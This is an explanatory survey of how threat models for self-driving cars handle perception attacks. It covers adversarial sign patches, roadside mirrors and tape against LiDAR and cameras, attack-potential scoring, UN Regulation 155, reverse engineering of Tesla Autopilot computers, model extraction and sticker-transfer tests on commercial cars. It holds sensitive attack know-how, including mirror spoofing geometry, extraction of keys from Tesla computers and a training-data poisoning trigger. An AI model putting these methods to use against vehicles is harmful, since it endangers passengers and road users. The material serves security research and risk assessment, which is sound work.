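In *Green Lights Forever* (2014), Ghena and colleagues studied a working system of networked traffic signals in Michigan, with the road agency's cooperation, and found that they could change the lights through the control network. A separate safety unit in such systems prevents conflicting green lights. This attack differs from a patch because the car's camera and model can both be right when they detect a red light, and the car should stop for it.

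| What the attacker changes | Effect on human drivers | How long it lasts | Who can do something about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern on a stop sign | Most would probably still stop | Until someone cleans or replaces the sign | The car maker can improve the model; the road authority can remove the pattern |
| Pattern on the road surface | Little, if it looks like dirt | Until it wears off or someone removes it | The car maker and the road authority |
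| Screen or paint on the attacker's own car | Little, apart from distraction | While the attacker stays near the victim | Mainly the car maker |
| Traffic-signal controller | The same false signal as the self-driving car gets | Until the operator restores the settings | Mainly the signal operator and its supplier |

The last column gives a sound reason to leave attacks on signal controllers out of a study of perception. Retraining the model would not help, and a car that learned to doubt red lights would be dangerous. The same reasoning doesn't justify leaving out patterns on signs, because a better model might read those signs correctly.

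A less obvious reason to leave out infrastructure tampering is that it can confuse human drivers too, so somebody will probably report it sooner, and the road authority already has to deal with it. But a robotaxi may arrive before anyone has reported the problem. It may also respond worse than a human driver, who will eventually work out what has happened when a signal stays red for ten minutes.

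Attacking a fixed target has the advantage of persistence, because a pattern on a sign can affect every susceptible car that passes after the attacker has left. A screen on a car, however, leaves less evidence.

Whether an attack is legal is a poor guide to whether a threat model should include it. Altering a traffic sign, breaking into a signal controller and broadcasting false satellite signals are generally illegal, whereas a screen on one's own car may be allowed. Sun and colleagues point out that advertising displays on the backs of vehicles are increasingly common, so the screen in their attack might not attract attention. But someone who plans to cause a crash or abduct a passenger is unlikely to be deterred by laws against tampering or false signals. These laws probably constrain researchers more, because they can't try such attacks on a public road without permission. That may explain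 some exclusions that papers justify in other ways.

### Mirrors, tape and projected images

A mirror beside the road can falsify a LiDAR's measurements without sending any signal of its own. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, describe two versions. In the first, a laser pulse hits the mirror, bounces onto another object and returns by the same path. The scanner assumes that the light travelled in a straight line, so the distance it records is:

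d_measured = d_LM + d_MS

Here d_LM is the distance from the scanner to the mirror, and d_MS is the distance from the mirror to the other object. If these are 10 and 4 metres, the scanner records a point 14 metres away in the direction of the mirror. The object appears to be behind the mirror, where the road may be empty. In one of their scenarios, the other object is the side of the victim's own car.

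The second version hides a real obstacle. The attacker angles the mirror so that the pulses miss the obstacle and go towards the sky or the ground, and the car may register the way as clear.

Yahia and colleagues tested mirrors outdoors against a LiDAR on the roof of a test vehicle, using materials that cost about $60. In experiments with Autoware, an open-source driving system, false LiDAR points led to unnecessary emergency braking. The attacker in their threat model has no access to the car's software or sensor data, and knows only the road layout and how such cars usually mount their LiDAR.

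The mirror attack weakens most of the usual reasons for excluding spoofing. It needs no laser or precise timing, and depends little on the make of LiDAR. Fingerprinting the pulses might not help, because the mirror reflects the scanner's own light. Placement is still a real constraint, since the attacker has to get the angle right for a moving car. Yahia and colleagues discuss possible defences, including thermal imaging and multiple sensors, but accept that these have practical limits.

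The paper calls the attack both "LiDAR spoofing" and a form of "physical-world adversarial example". Both names are defensible, because the attacker only places an object in the scene, as in a physical-world attack, but the effect is a false sensor record, as in spoofing.

Tape and film have the same problem, and also require the attacker to touch the car. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) separates scene manipulation from camera-side manipulation, which includes both stickers on the lens and the scratches studied in the paper.

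At the vehicle security conference VehicleSec in August 2026, researchers from Munich presented *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, a paper on using tape to attack both LiDAR and cameras. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, points out that both sensors are accessible from outside the car and that owners rarely check them for tape. That makes the attack easier than one through the diagnostic port, which is usually inside a locked car. A robotaxi company could also inspect its sensors between trips, a defence that has no equivalent for signs all over a city.

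Papers differ on whether a threat model with "no physical access" rules out tape. Sun and colleagues exclude attacks that need direct physical access to the vehicle. Their wording covers tape, although their example is a device plugged into the internal network. In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, "physical access" covers both interfering with exposed sensors and moving objects in the surroundings, so even putting a sticker on a stop sign requires it.

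Shen and colleagues distinguish projector attacks by where the light is aimed. An image projected on the road is physically there and the camera records it correctly, whereas light aimed into the lens falsifies the recording. Xu and colleagues instead class light projection as "camera spoofing", along with stickers. Unlike a sticker, a projected image can disappear instantly. Zhang and colleagues cite one attack that switches its projection on and off in short bursts to evade anomaly-detection software.

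| Case | Does the attacker send a signal? | Is the sensor's record accurate? | Does the attacker touch the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on a sign | No | Yes | No |
| Image projected on the road | Yes, onto the scene | Yes | No |
| Mirror beside the road | No | No | No |
| Film or tape over a sensor | No | No | Yes |
| Laser aimed at a sensor | Yes, into the sensor | No | No |
| False satellite signal | Yes, into the receiver | No | No |

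Even the middle column depends on where the sensor is considered to end. When Bhupathiraju and colleagues showed repeating patterns to stereo cameras, the images were accurate but the distances were wrong. The sensor's record was therefore correct if the sensor is only the pair of lenses, but false if it is the whole commercial camera, which calculates distances itself.

### How papers word their exclusions

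No standard list of exclusions seems to exist. Researchers write their own, and short phrases leave some attacks on neither side of the line.

| Study | Wording | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Excludes "attacks that directly target sensors" | Whether a roadside mirror targets the sensor or the scene |
| Jiao and colleagues | The attacker "cannot hack through software interfaces nor modify the victim vehicle" | Whether light aimed at a camera counts as changing the surroundings |
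| Dash and colleagues | Camera projection attacks "are out of our scope" | Whether this covers images on the road as well as light into the lens |
| Xu and colleagues | The attacker can "change the external environment or interfere with the sensor data" | Where a changed scene stops and spoofing begins |

Xu and colleagues leave out jamming, which blocks a sensor instead of feeding it false data, because it gives the attacker less control, is easy to detect and already has countermeasures. Those are fair reasons in a survey of precise deception. But an attacker who only wants the car to stop may not need precision, so the argument for considering simpler attacks also applies to jamming.

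Spoofing has always been fairly common in the research. In their 2022 survey, Shen and colleagues found that 63.0% of the attacks used physical-world routes, 27.8% used sensor attacks and 11.1% used cyber-layer routes. The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, presumably because some attacks used more than one route. Like the survey's figures on attacker knowledge, they describe earlier research.

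The shares also depend heavily on how attacks are labeled. Attacks that change the surface of an object, for example with a patch or a projector, made up half of the attacks that Shen and colleagues counted. Xu and colleagues would call most of these camera spoofing, which would make spoofing the most common kind of attack in the same papers.

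## The case for a threat model of the whole vehicle

A passenger whose car runs a stop sign is in the same danger whether someone stuck a pattern on the sign or took over the driving computer. A narrow study may have good reasons for each attack it excludes, but passengers are still exposed to those attacks. Critics of narrow scope therefore want a threat model that starts from the harm and covers every way an attacker could cause it.

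### The cheapest route, alone or combined

Suppose an attacker can reach the same goal by several routes, and C_r is the cost of route r in money, effort and risk of getting caught. An attacker who compares them pays:

C_vehicle = min over r of C_r

In a hypothetical case, designing a pattern takes 30 days of work and breaking into the driving computer takes 100. A defence that makes patterns ten times harder to design raises the time needed for a pattern attack to 300 days, but the time needed to attack the car rises only to 100, because the attacker can break into the computer instead. If removing the sign, which takes an hour, would suit the attacker just as well, the defence makes no difference. A study limited to patterns would report a tenfold improvement in both cases.

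The minimum applies only to routes that achieve the attacker's goal, so a threat model of the whole vehicle must list goals as well as routes, which makes it much longer.

The formula also treats the routes as alternatives, but an attacker may use one to make another easier. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* describes side-channel attacks, which infer a model's structure or parameters from physical traces such as computing time or power consumption. These attacks don't change how the car drives, but the information they recover can make an adversarial pattern easier to design. A patch study that assumes the attacker already has the weights would therefore miss part of the attack, as would a side-channel study that stops once the weights are recovered.

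A defence against one attack can also make another easier. The same survey cites evidence that adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist altered images, can help an outsider find out whether a particular image was in the training data. This is a privacy risk if a company trains on footage from its customers' cars, and a team that measured only resistance to patches would miss it.

Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about the car industry in *GARAGE*. They write that risk assessments often cover one electronic control unit at a time, although safety-critical attacks usually pass through several components. In the attack on the Jeep, for example, the intruders came in over the cellular network, reached the entertainment system and then went through a gateway to the CAN bus. Someone who assessed only the entertainment system could easily have rated the possible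 harm as minor.

GARAGE uses language models to propose such chains, drawing on 12,786 records of software vulnerabilities and 140 documents about security events. When Pi and colleagues score a proposed chain, they count every step after an invalid one as failed. They tested the tool on four known attacks, against a Jeep, a Mercedes-Benz, a Nissan and a BMW. All four were intrusions into the car's computers, so the tests don't show whether the tool would find a chain that ends with a misleading sign.

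### From the training data to the road

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* follows a car's vision system through design, development, testing, deployment and use. It groups eight kinds of attack by whether they target the data, the model or the input.

| Target | Attack | What the attacker does | Access usually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Poisoning | Adds, deletes or changes training data | Privileged access to the data pipeline |
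| Data | Exfiltration | Steals training data, weights or algorithms | An insider, malware or poorly protected storage |
| Model | Extraction | Copies the model or its behaviour | Repeated remote queries |
| Model | Logic corruption | Changes the model's parameters or structure | Privileged access to the model pipeline |
| Model | Membership inference | Finds out whether an item was in the training data | Repeated remote queries |
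| Model | Side channel | Infers the model from timing, power use and similar traces | Privileged access, or a long time close to the hardware |
| Input | Evasion | Alters what the sensors record or how the model reads it | Often only a line of sight |
| Input | Man in the middle | Intercepts or changes data between sensors and software | Access to a communication link |

A study that begins with a finished car on the road can miss data poisoning. An attacker with access to the training data could add pictures of stop signs with a particular sticker and label them as something else. The trained model would classify ordinary stop signs correctly and fail only on those with the sticker. To an observer on the street, this would look the same as an adversarial patch, but the attacker would have done most of the work before the car was built, and the best defence might be to check the training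 data. According to the survey, a targeted attack like this can succeed with a few carefully chosen examples, whereas making the whole model worse usually takes broader access.

The survey concludes that inputs are the most exposed of the three targets, because an attacker can use cheap objects without first gaining access to the car. It rates the capability needed to attack a camera as low, citing a printed patch as an example. LiDAR gets a medium rating because the attacker needs a calibrated laser, and radar gets medium to high. These ratings come from comparing published work, not from a single experiment covering all three sensors.

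The low rating for patches accurately reflects the access needed to put one up, but designing one requires white-box access to the model in most published attacks. A threat model that records only the access needed on the road therefore makes these attacks look easier than they are.

This is also a threat model for the vision system, not the whole vehicle. It covers control software and messages from other vehicles only where they affect the vision system or depend on it, so a forged brake command is outside its scope. Even for vision, one list won't suit every car. The survey lists 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no LiDAR on recent Teslas, but 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radars on Waymo's sixth-generation system, so false laser returns are a problem only for Waymo's system.

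### What UN Regulation 155 names

Manufacturers in many countries already have to assess the whole vehicle. *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) sets the cyber security requirements for approving a new type of vehicle. The manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" that considers the vehicle's parts and how they interact with one another and with external systems. The approval authority must refuse to approve a vehicle type if the manufacturer hasn't done this assessment.

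According to GlobalAutoRegs (2023), a service that tracks vehicle rules, 58 parties applied the regulation at the time of a June 2023 vote. The United States isn't one of them, so a robotaxi in San Francisco doesn't need this approval.

Annex 5 of the regulation lists about 30 broad threats, with examples and mitigations. They include attacks on the manufacturer's servers, malicious messages on the CAN bus, corrupted updates and devices plugged into the diagnostic port. The list does not include attacks that mislead a perception model by changing the scene, and even the closest entries are a poor match for them.

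| Entry | Example in the annex | Listed mitigation | Fit with a pattern on a stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | False messages from other vehicles or from navigation satellites | Verify that messages are authentic and intact | A sign has no signature to verify |
| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | The camera works normally, and nobody has accessed it |
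| 32.1 | A magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | The attacker never touches the car |

Comparing data from different sources could help catch manipulated sensor data. The annex suggests this as a mitigation for attempts to get around monitoring systems. A car could do something similar by comparing its camera image with a map of stop signs.

Manufacturers can't ignore a threat just because the annex omits it, since the assessment must also cover "any other relevant risk". For a car that drives itself, the better reading seems to be that a sticker on a sign counts as such a risk. The regulation defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may lead to harm, and the camera and its computer are electronic. But the regulation also defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components".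 A manufacturer could argue that a sticker isn't a cyber threat, and an authority could accept that argument.

Recent amendments haven't settled the matter. In January 2024 a supplement improved the explanations and examples for spoofing. The entry on false messages used to mention radio messages between vehicles in a platoon, and it now mentions those that vehicles use to announce themselves or coordinate manoeuvres, which are still radio messages. A further supplement came into force in January 2025.

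GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) records that in September 2026 the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles adopted a draft to clarify the regulation's scope, with a vote due in March 2027. In April the United Kingdom had proposed changes to the tables in Annex 5, and GlobalAutoRegs summarises these as covering spoofed messages, code injection, malware and similar threats. Perception doesn't seem to be the focus of these revisions.

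Another proposal, to approve components separately, could make assessments narrower. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026), the group that prepares amendments discussed the idea at its summer 2026 meeting, and the United Kingdom is to draft a text. Separate approval might save suppliers a lot of repeated work, but somebody would still have to check what happens when an approved camera feeds an approved driving computer.

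### How engineers assess an attack

UN Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment but doesn't prescribe a scoring method. Manufacturers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cyber security engineering published in 2021. The Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, advises in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page updated in May 2026, that the regulation's requirements map closely to the standard.

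The standard's threat analysis and risk assessment starts with what is worth protecting and the damage that could follow if someone compromised it. The analyst rates the impact of that damage, works out what could cause it, and traces the attack paths, or sequences of steps an attacker could take. The analyst then rates the feasibility of each path, combines impact and feasibility into a risk value, and decides whether to reduce, avoid, share or accept the risk.

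This procedure closely matches the whole-vehicle argument because it treats "the car enters the junction without stopping" as one damage scenario with one impact rating, and the five routes past a stop sign as different paths to it. But the standard prescribes a process and doesn't supply a fixed list of threats, so the assessment includes a perception-level attack only if an analyst thinks of it.

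ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It extends existing safety engineering to inadequate outputs and systematic errors in AI components, as well as to hardware faults. It addresses failures such as a detector missing a stop sign because of glare. If an attacker's pattern makes the detector miss the same sign, the error may look identical, and evidence about how the detector fails and how the rest of the car responds would be useful in both cases. However, because ISO/PAS 8800 is about safety, the difficulty of the attack still has to be assessed separately.

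Safety engineers and security engineers can both miss a perception attack. The safety engineers may consider only unintentional errors, while the security engineers look for ways into the computers. Perhaps the strongest practical argument for a single threat model is that somebody would have to take responsibility for these attacks.

### Attack potential

One way to rate an attack's feasibility under ISO/SAE 21434 is to add up what the attacker needs. Security evaluators used this "attack potential" method for other computer products long before car makers did. Its five factors are the time needed to find the weakness and prepare the attack, the attacker's expertise, the attacker's knowledge of the "item" (the vehicle system under attack), the window of opportunity, and equipment.

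The table gives the point values in common use. They are examples that a company may adapt, and anyone doing a real assessment should check them against the standard.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time (T) | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to a month 4; up to six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise (E) | Layperson 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the item (K) | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
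| Window of opportunity (W) | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment (Q) | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke 9 |

The total is:

A = T + E + K + W + Q

A higher total means the attack is more demanding and therefore less feasible. Feasibility is rated high for totals up to 13, medium for 14 to 19, low for 20 to 24, and very low for 25 or more.

The scores below are illustrative, and no manufacturer or standards body has endorsed them. They assume an attacker who starts without a ready-made attack. For the pattern on the sign, the attacker is an expert who spends up to a month developing it with confidential information about the model, and then needs only a printer and a short time at the junction.

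| Route past the stop sign | T + E + K + W + Q | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern on the sign | 4 + 6 + 7 + 1 + 0 | 18 | Medium |
| Removal of the sign | 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 | 1 | High |
| Light shone into the camera | 4 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 | 18 | Medium |
| Device on the diagnostic port | 4 + 6 + 7 + 4 + 4 | 25 | Very low |
| Remote compromise of the driving computer | 17 + 8 + 7 + 0 + 4 | 36 | Very low |

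In the first row, 17 of the 18 points come from designing the pattern and only one from putting it up, so the survey can reasonably call a printed patch a low-capability attack even though the method gives it a medium rating.

If the confidential information became public, perhaps because the manufacturer adopted an open-source model, and nothing else changed, the knowledge score would fall from 7 to 0.

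| Route | Total with confidential knowledge | Total with public knowledge | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern on the sign | 18 | 11 | Medium to high |
| Device on the diagnostic port | 25 | 18 | Very low to medium |
| Remote compromise | 36 | 29 | None |

Removing the sign never required confidential knowledge, so its score stays at 1. The light attack required restricted knowledge, which is worth 3 points. Making that knowledge public too would lower the attack's total to 15, which is still medium.

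The change in the pattern's rating doesn't depend much on the other scores chosen here. The medium band covers six points and the low band five, so a seven-point drop always moves a total out of either band. With these values, making confidential knowledge public changes the rating of any attack that starts between 14 and 31 points. An attack that starts below 14 is already rated high, and one that starts at 32 or above stays very low.

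A threat model's assumption about the attacker's knowledge can determine whether anyone tests the car against a given attack. UN Regulation 155 directs authorities to focus their tests on, but not limit them to, risks rated high in the assessment. If an analyst assumes that nobody outside the company knows the model, a pattern attack may rank too low to be tested.

Preparation time can matter even more than knowledge. If the pattern took slightly more than a month to prepare, its time score would rise from 4 to 17 and its total from 18 to 31. Even if the attacker needed only public knowledge, the total would be 24, which is a low rating. A paper that reports the attacker's knowledge but not the preparation time omits a factor that changes the score by 13 points here, more than the method allows for strictly confidential knowledge.

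The factors also tend to change together. If someone publishes a working pattern, the next attacker needs no expertise, no knowledge of the model and less than a day, so the total falls from 18 to 1, the same total as for removing the sign. The total for a remote exploit could fall almost as far after publication, until the manufacturer fixed the vulnerability. An assessment is therefore valid only for the date it was made, and the regulation requires manufacturers to keep theirs current and monitor for new attacks.

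### What one scale can hide

Attack potential measures the effort an attack takes but doesn't include its success rate. A pattern that fools the car nine times in ten gets the same total as one that works once in ten, unless the analyst adds time for repeated attempts. The total also doesn't include how many people want to carry out the attack. If it is calculated for one car, it doesn't show that a remote exploit might work on thousands.

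The method was built for attacks on a product, so some scores are hard to assign for attacks on the vehicle's surroundings. "Window of opportunity" normally describes access to the vehicle or its systems. Someone who changes a sign needs access to the junction instead, and two analysts could reasonably score that access differently.

*Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* scores 42 threats to a self-driving car using DREAD, an older scheme that averages scores for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. "Adversarial visual input" gets 3.8, tied for the highest score with GPS spoofing, flooding of the CAN bus and a few others. This supports putting perception attacks on the same list as other threats to the vehicle.

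However, the list also has an entry for tampering with the environment, which includes attacks with printed images. That entry gets only 2.8, mainly because its scores for exploitability and affected users are both 1, compared with 4 for adversarial visual input. A printed pattern could go under either heading. The paper also contains arithmetic errors. For example, the five scores for an overflow attack on the modem average 3.2, but the table gives 2.6. If the scores are unreliable, a manufacturer may pay for the wrong defence first, even if the list is complete.

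### A full list and a test boundary

Researchers who run narrow experiments can accept that a manufacturer needs the full list. But they argue that an experiment has to be limited, because a team that mixes several attacks in one run can't tell which one caused a crash.

Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues wrote *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems* for the French research project PRISSMA, to support security tests for the AI in automated transport. But they began with the complete service, including roadside units, traffic control, ticketing and the developers' own premises, because a threat to some other function might affect the AI. They analysed this wider set of threats before selecting those for which the project should provide tests.

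Their table shows which assets are exposed to each of seven sources of attack: radio signals, rogue communication stations, the internet, users, administrators, the vehicle's internal network and the roadside. Environment perception is exposed to all seven. Updates to the AI software are exposed only to the internet, users and administrators. A team that tests roadside patterns can see from such a table that it has covered one of the seven ways to attack perception, and another team can then test a different one.

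This seems a better division of labour than asking every study to cover everything, but it works only if the narrow studies report what the full assessment needs. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* proposes a useful standard for what to report: the model and how it was trained, the attacker's knowledge and access, the limits on the alteration, the defences in place, the number of trials and the statistical analysis. It also suggests measures of the effect on driving, such as collisions, emergency braking and lane departures.

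That proposal covers most of what an analyst would need to judge the attack's effect, but it omits preparation time, expertise and equipment, which are three of the five factors in attack potential. Apruzzese and colleagues found that papers rarely report this kind of information. The table combines the two sets of requirements.

| What the assessment needs | What a narrow study should report |
|---|---|
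| Elapsed time | Working days spent finding the weakness and preparing the attack, including failed attempts |
| Expertise | The skills used, and whether an untrained person could repeat the attack from the published files |
| Knowledge | Each fact about the model, sensors, software and route that the attack used, and its source |
| Window of opportunity | Where the attacker has to be, for how long, and whether the victim's route must be known |
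| Equipment | Every item used, its price, and anything the team had to build |
| Impact | What the car did, at what speed, in how many trials and with which defences running |
| Links to other attacks | What must already have happened, and what the result would give an attacker for a later step |

Sato and colleagues' road-patch study already gives the impact in a usable form, because it measures whether the car leaves its lane before a typical driver can react. A detector's error rate would be much harder to use, since the analyst would have to guess how many missed frames would make the car fail to stop.

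The assessment should state the study's exclusions as conditions. For example, "the result assumes that nobody can change the camera images after the sensor records them" is much more useful to a manufacturer than "software exploits are out of scope", because its engineers can check the condition on their own cars. If the condition is false, they know which other attack path to assess.

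## Can attackers get the knowledge, and do they need it?

Under the attack-potential method, the feasibility rating of a patterned stop sign attack can rise from medium to high if knowledge of the car's perception model becomes public. Researchers who assume an informed attacker expect that knowledge to get out eventually, as Kerckhoffs's principle advises. Those who assume an uninformed attacker doubt that outsiders can get it or would bother to try. Both sides have some evidence, but it varies a lot by kind of knowledge.

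### Five kinds of knowledge

| Kind of knowledge | What the attacker gains | Main obstacle in a closed production car |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact gradients and unlimited private testing | Encryption and secure hardware |
| Architecture | A better choice of surrogate model | Closed firmware |
| Model outputs | A way to tell which of two patterns works better | The driver sees only a small part of them |
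| Sensor parameters | A prediction of how a pattern will look to the camera | Little, once the attacker knows the make |
| Planning rules | Which errors will affect the driving, and how long they must last | Closed software, although the car's behaviour reveals some rules |

Sensor parameters are probably the easiest to get. Chi, Msahli and colleagues survey more than 50 attacks in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*. They treat a car's make as semi-public because anyone can see it. They assume an attacker can learn the sensor parameters from the make, and may have the money to buy the same sensors or even the same car. But they regard the networks as confidential, so their attacker has to use an open-source model that does the same job.

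OpenPilot's developer publishes its code and trained model, so an attacker doesn't need a substitute model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, used the published model to compute gradients. They altered the image of the vehicle ahead in recorded driving video and measured how far off the model's distance estimate was. For vehicles within 20 metres, the strongest gradient attack caused an average error of 34.45 metres, compared with 0.30 metres for random noise.

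Knowing the weights therefore seems to help enormously, but random noise is a very weak baseline, since it doesn't even use the model's outputs. In the same paper, a stop-sign detector found 63.1% of the signs under random noise, 61.0% under a one-step gradient attack, and 89.3% under the method that had worked best on distance. A stronger attack method shouldn't do worse than noise under the same limits, so the settings probably differed or didn't suit the task. These experiments show that anyone with full knowledge of OpenPilot's model can attack it, but they are a poor measure of how much that knowledge helps against a moving car.

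### Opening Tesla's computer

Tesla's Autopilot is closed, but researchers have gained access to its internals more than once. Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, assume an attacker who owns a car of the same model as the victim's and starts with no knowledge of its lane detection. They reverse engineered the firmware of a Model S with 2018 software and located the camera image that goes into the lane-detection network and the lane image that comes out. They also found a file that gives the size of the data in each layer, so they learned something about the architecture. They did not use the weights or any gradients.

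The network's outputs were enough to plan the attack. The lane image has 640 × 416 values, each giving the network's confidence that a point belongs to a lane line. A search program could therefore compare possible road markings by how visible the markings were and how strong a false lane they produced. The results depended heavily on location, with the best score ranging from about 108 to 579 across five scenes, so the attacker needs to know the road as well as the car.

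In the driving test, the stickers led the car 5.1 metres off course and into the oncoming lane at about 40 km/h. Jing and colleagues calculate that this takes 0.918 seconds, less than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds a driver needs to react to something unexpected. But the calculation seems to assume that the car is already heading about 30 degrees away from its lane, so a real driver may have slightly longer. Tesla confirmed that the attack can change the car's behaviour and stressed that drivers must pay full attention, but did not mention any plan to fix the problem.

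This result doesn't fit either side's assumptions well. The attacker didn't need the weights but had to get into the computer of a car of the same model. Keen Security Lab's remote compromise in 2019 suggests this doesn't always require taking the car apart.

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin reported a deeper intrusion in December 2023. According to CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the summary of their talk at the Chaos Computer Club's annual congress, they gained full control of an Autopilot computer and could extract arbitrary code and user data. They also extracted cryptographic keys, including one that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers. The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode* reports that they bought the circuit board from a scrap dealer and spent a few hundred euros on tools. They used the board to reconstruct videos and location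 data from a former owner's trips.

The talk's summary does not claim that the team recovered the driving model's weights. Keysight's *Dashboard of a self-driving car* (2024), a blog post by a test-equipment company, says the team extracted some proprietary Tesla material but encryption made part of the data inaccessible. Access to the computer therefore does not necessarily give an attacker the model, although news reports can easily give the impression that it does.

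*Glitching AP4*, a later set of slides by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, describes how Tesla protects the weights on its newer Hardware 4 computer. The computer downloads them encrypted and decrypts them only in secure memory, which the decrypted weights never leave. However, the slides list the weights' encryption key among the things an intruder can extract. Someone with that key and the encrypted file could presumably decrypt the weights elsewhere, but the slides don't report that anyone has done so. Kühnapfel and colleagues consider the intrusion a threat to Tesla's weights, and they name research on adversarial attacks as one use for this kind of access. They also warn that time for outside analysis is running out.

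In work on Teslas, a skilled team with its own hardware has obtained code, keys and user data, and another has read a network's inputs and outputs. Recovering the weights of a current Tesla therefore looks plausible, but it would take much more than knowing what car the victim drives.

### Copying a model from its answers

An attacker who cannot steal the model's weights may be able to imitate the model. In model extraction, the attacker sends the target many inputs and trains a surrogate on its outputs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes ways to do this with fewer queries, such as starting from a pre-trained model or choosing inputs likely to be the most informative.

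*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) distinguishes extraction, which copies a model by querying it, from stealing the model file. Extraction works only if the attacker can query the model repeatedly and its outputs are specific enough to learn from. A few hundred queries may be enough to copy a simple function, but a complex one generally takes many more queries or more detailed outputs. A driving model that reads camera images is presumably among the harder ones to copy.

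An attacker at the roadside gets far too few answers to copy a car's model this way. With the access that Jing and colleagues had, an attacker gets more than 266,000 output values for every image and can keep feeding in images. That might well be enough to train a useful surrogate of the lane detector, though the team didn't try it because they could search on the real network. An attacker who buys a car and opens its computer could therefore get most of the benefits of having the weights without obtaining them.

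### Published attacks on four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, the conference paper on Wang's tests of commercial sign recognition, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) asked whether an attacker needs any of this access. They write that there is no effective general method for reverse engineering these systems, so their attacker develops attacks on other models and relies on them transferring to the commercial ones.

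The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They don't say which model each car is, only that all four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Car C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed-limit signs, and C2 recognises both, which makes five pairs of car and sign.

For each pair, they tested three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the detector. They built each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for 30 combinations in all. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed to react, so the study measured sign recognition and not braking.

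Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two, both against the stop sign on C2, worked on all three passes. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

This is good evidence that a stranger can't take a published pattern and expect it to work on any car. It is weaker evidence about each combination, because a pattern that worked half the time would fail three times in a row one time in eight. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems generous, since they count sales of all five brands, including the one they didn't test, and treat one model as representative of its brand.

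The average also understates the chances of an attacker who can test patterns on a car first. Someone who picked a car, a sign and a pattern at random from the study would have had a one in fifteen chance of success. But two of the six patterns worked every time on a stop sign against C2. An attacker who bought a C2 and drove it past all six would have found a reliable attack without opening the car's computer or seeing any model output beyond what the dashboard showed.

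### A car that remembers the sign

Wang and colleagues found that the attacks did so much worse on commercial cars partly because of how the cars store detected signs. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position, which the researchers call "spatial memorization". They discovered this rule by watching the car's display, which shows that outsiders can learn some of a proprietary system's rules without access to its software.

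Memory makes it harder to hide a sign because the attack has to succeed every time the car could detect it. Adding a fake sign becomes easier, since one false detection is enough. If the car has m separate chances to detect and remember a sign, and the attack succeeds with probability x on each, the chances of overall success are:

hiding a sign: xᵐ

adding a fake sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.8 and m = 5, hiding a sign works about 33% of the time and adding one works more than 99.9% of the time, even though the average success rate over all camera frames would be 80% in both cases.

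Wang and colleagues applied a fuller version of this model, in which the success rate varies with distance, to tests where the attacker knew the research model completely. The success rates of the three hiding attacks fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2%. So an attacker who has the weights can still fail if the pattern is designed for a single image and the car combines many. For hiding attacks, knowing that the car remembers signs may be as useful as knowing the weights, and it is much easier to find out.

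However, memory doesn't fully explain the results on the commercial cars. Every attack on C1 failed, even though it has no such memory, and both successful attacks were on C2, which does. With so few cars tested, both successes could have been on C2 by chance, but something other than memory must have made the patterns fail on C1. Wang and colleagues say only that memory might be a major factor.

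The low test speed may also have made hiding attacks look less effective than they would be on a road. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres to a sign at 5 mph, but just over 2 seconds at 30 mph. Suppose the car gets one chance each second to remember the sign, and the attack blocks 90% of these chances. The sign would then stay hidden for the whole approach about a quarter of the time at 5 mph and about 80% of the time at 30 mph. This calculation ignores motion blur and other effects of speed, and it treats the chances as independent, although successive views of the same sign are not. Even so, it is a reason not to use 6.67% as an estimate for normal traffic.

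### What transfer between research models is worth

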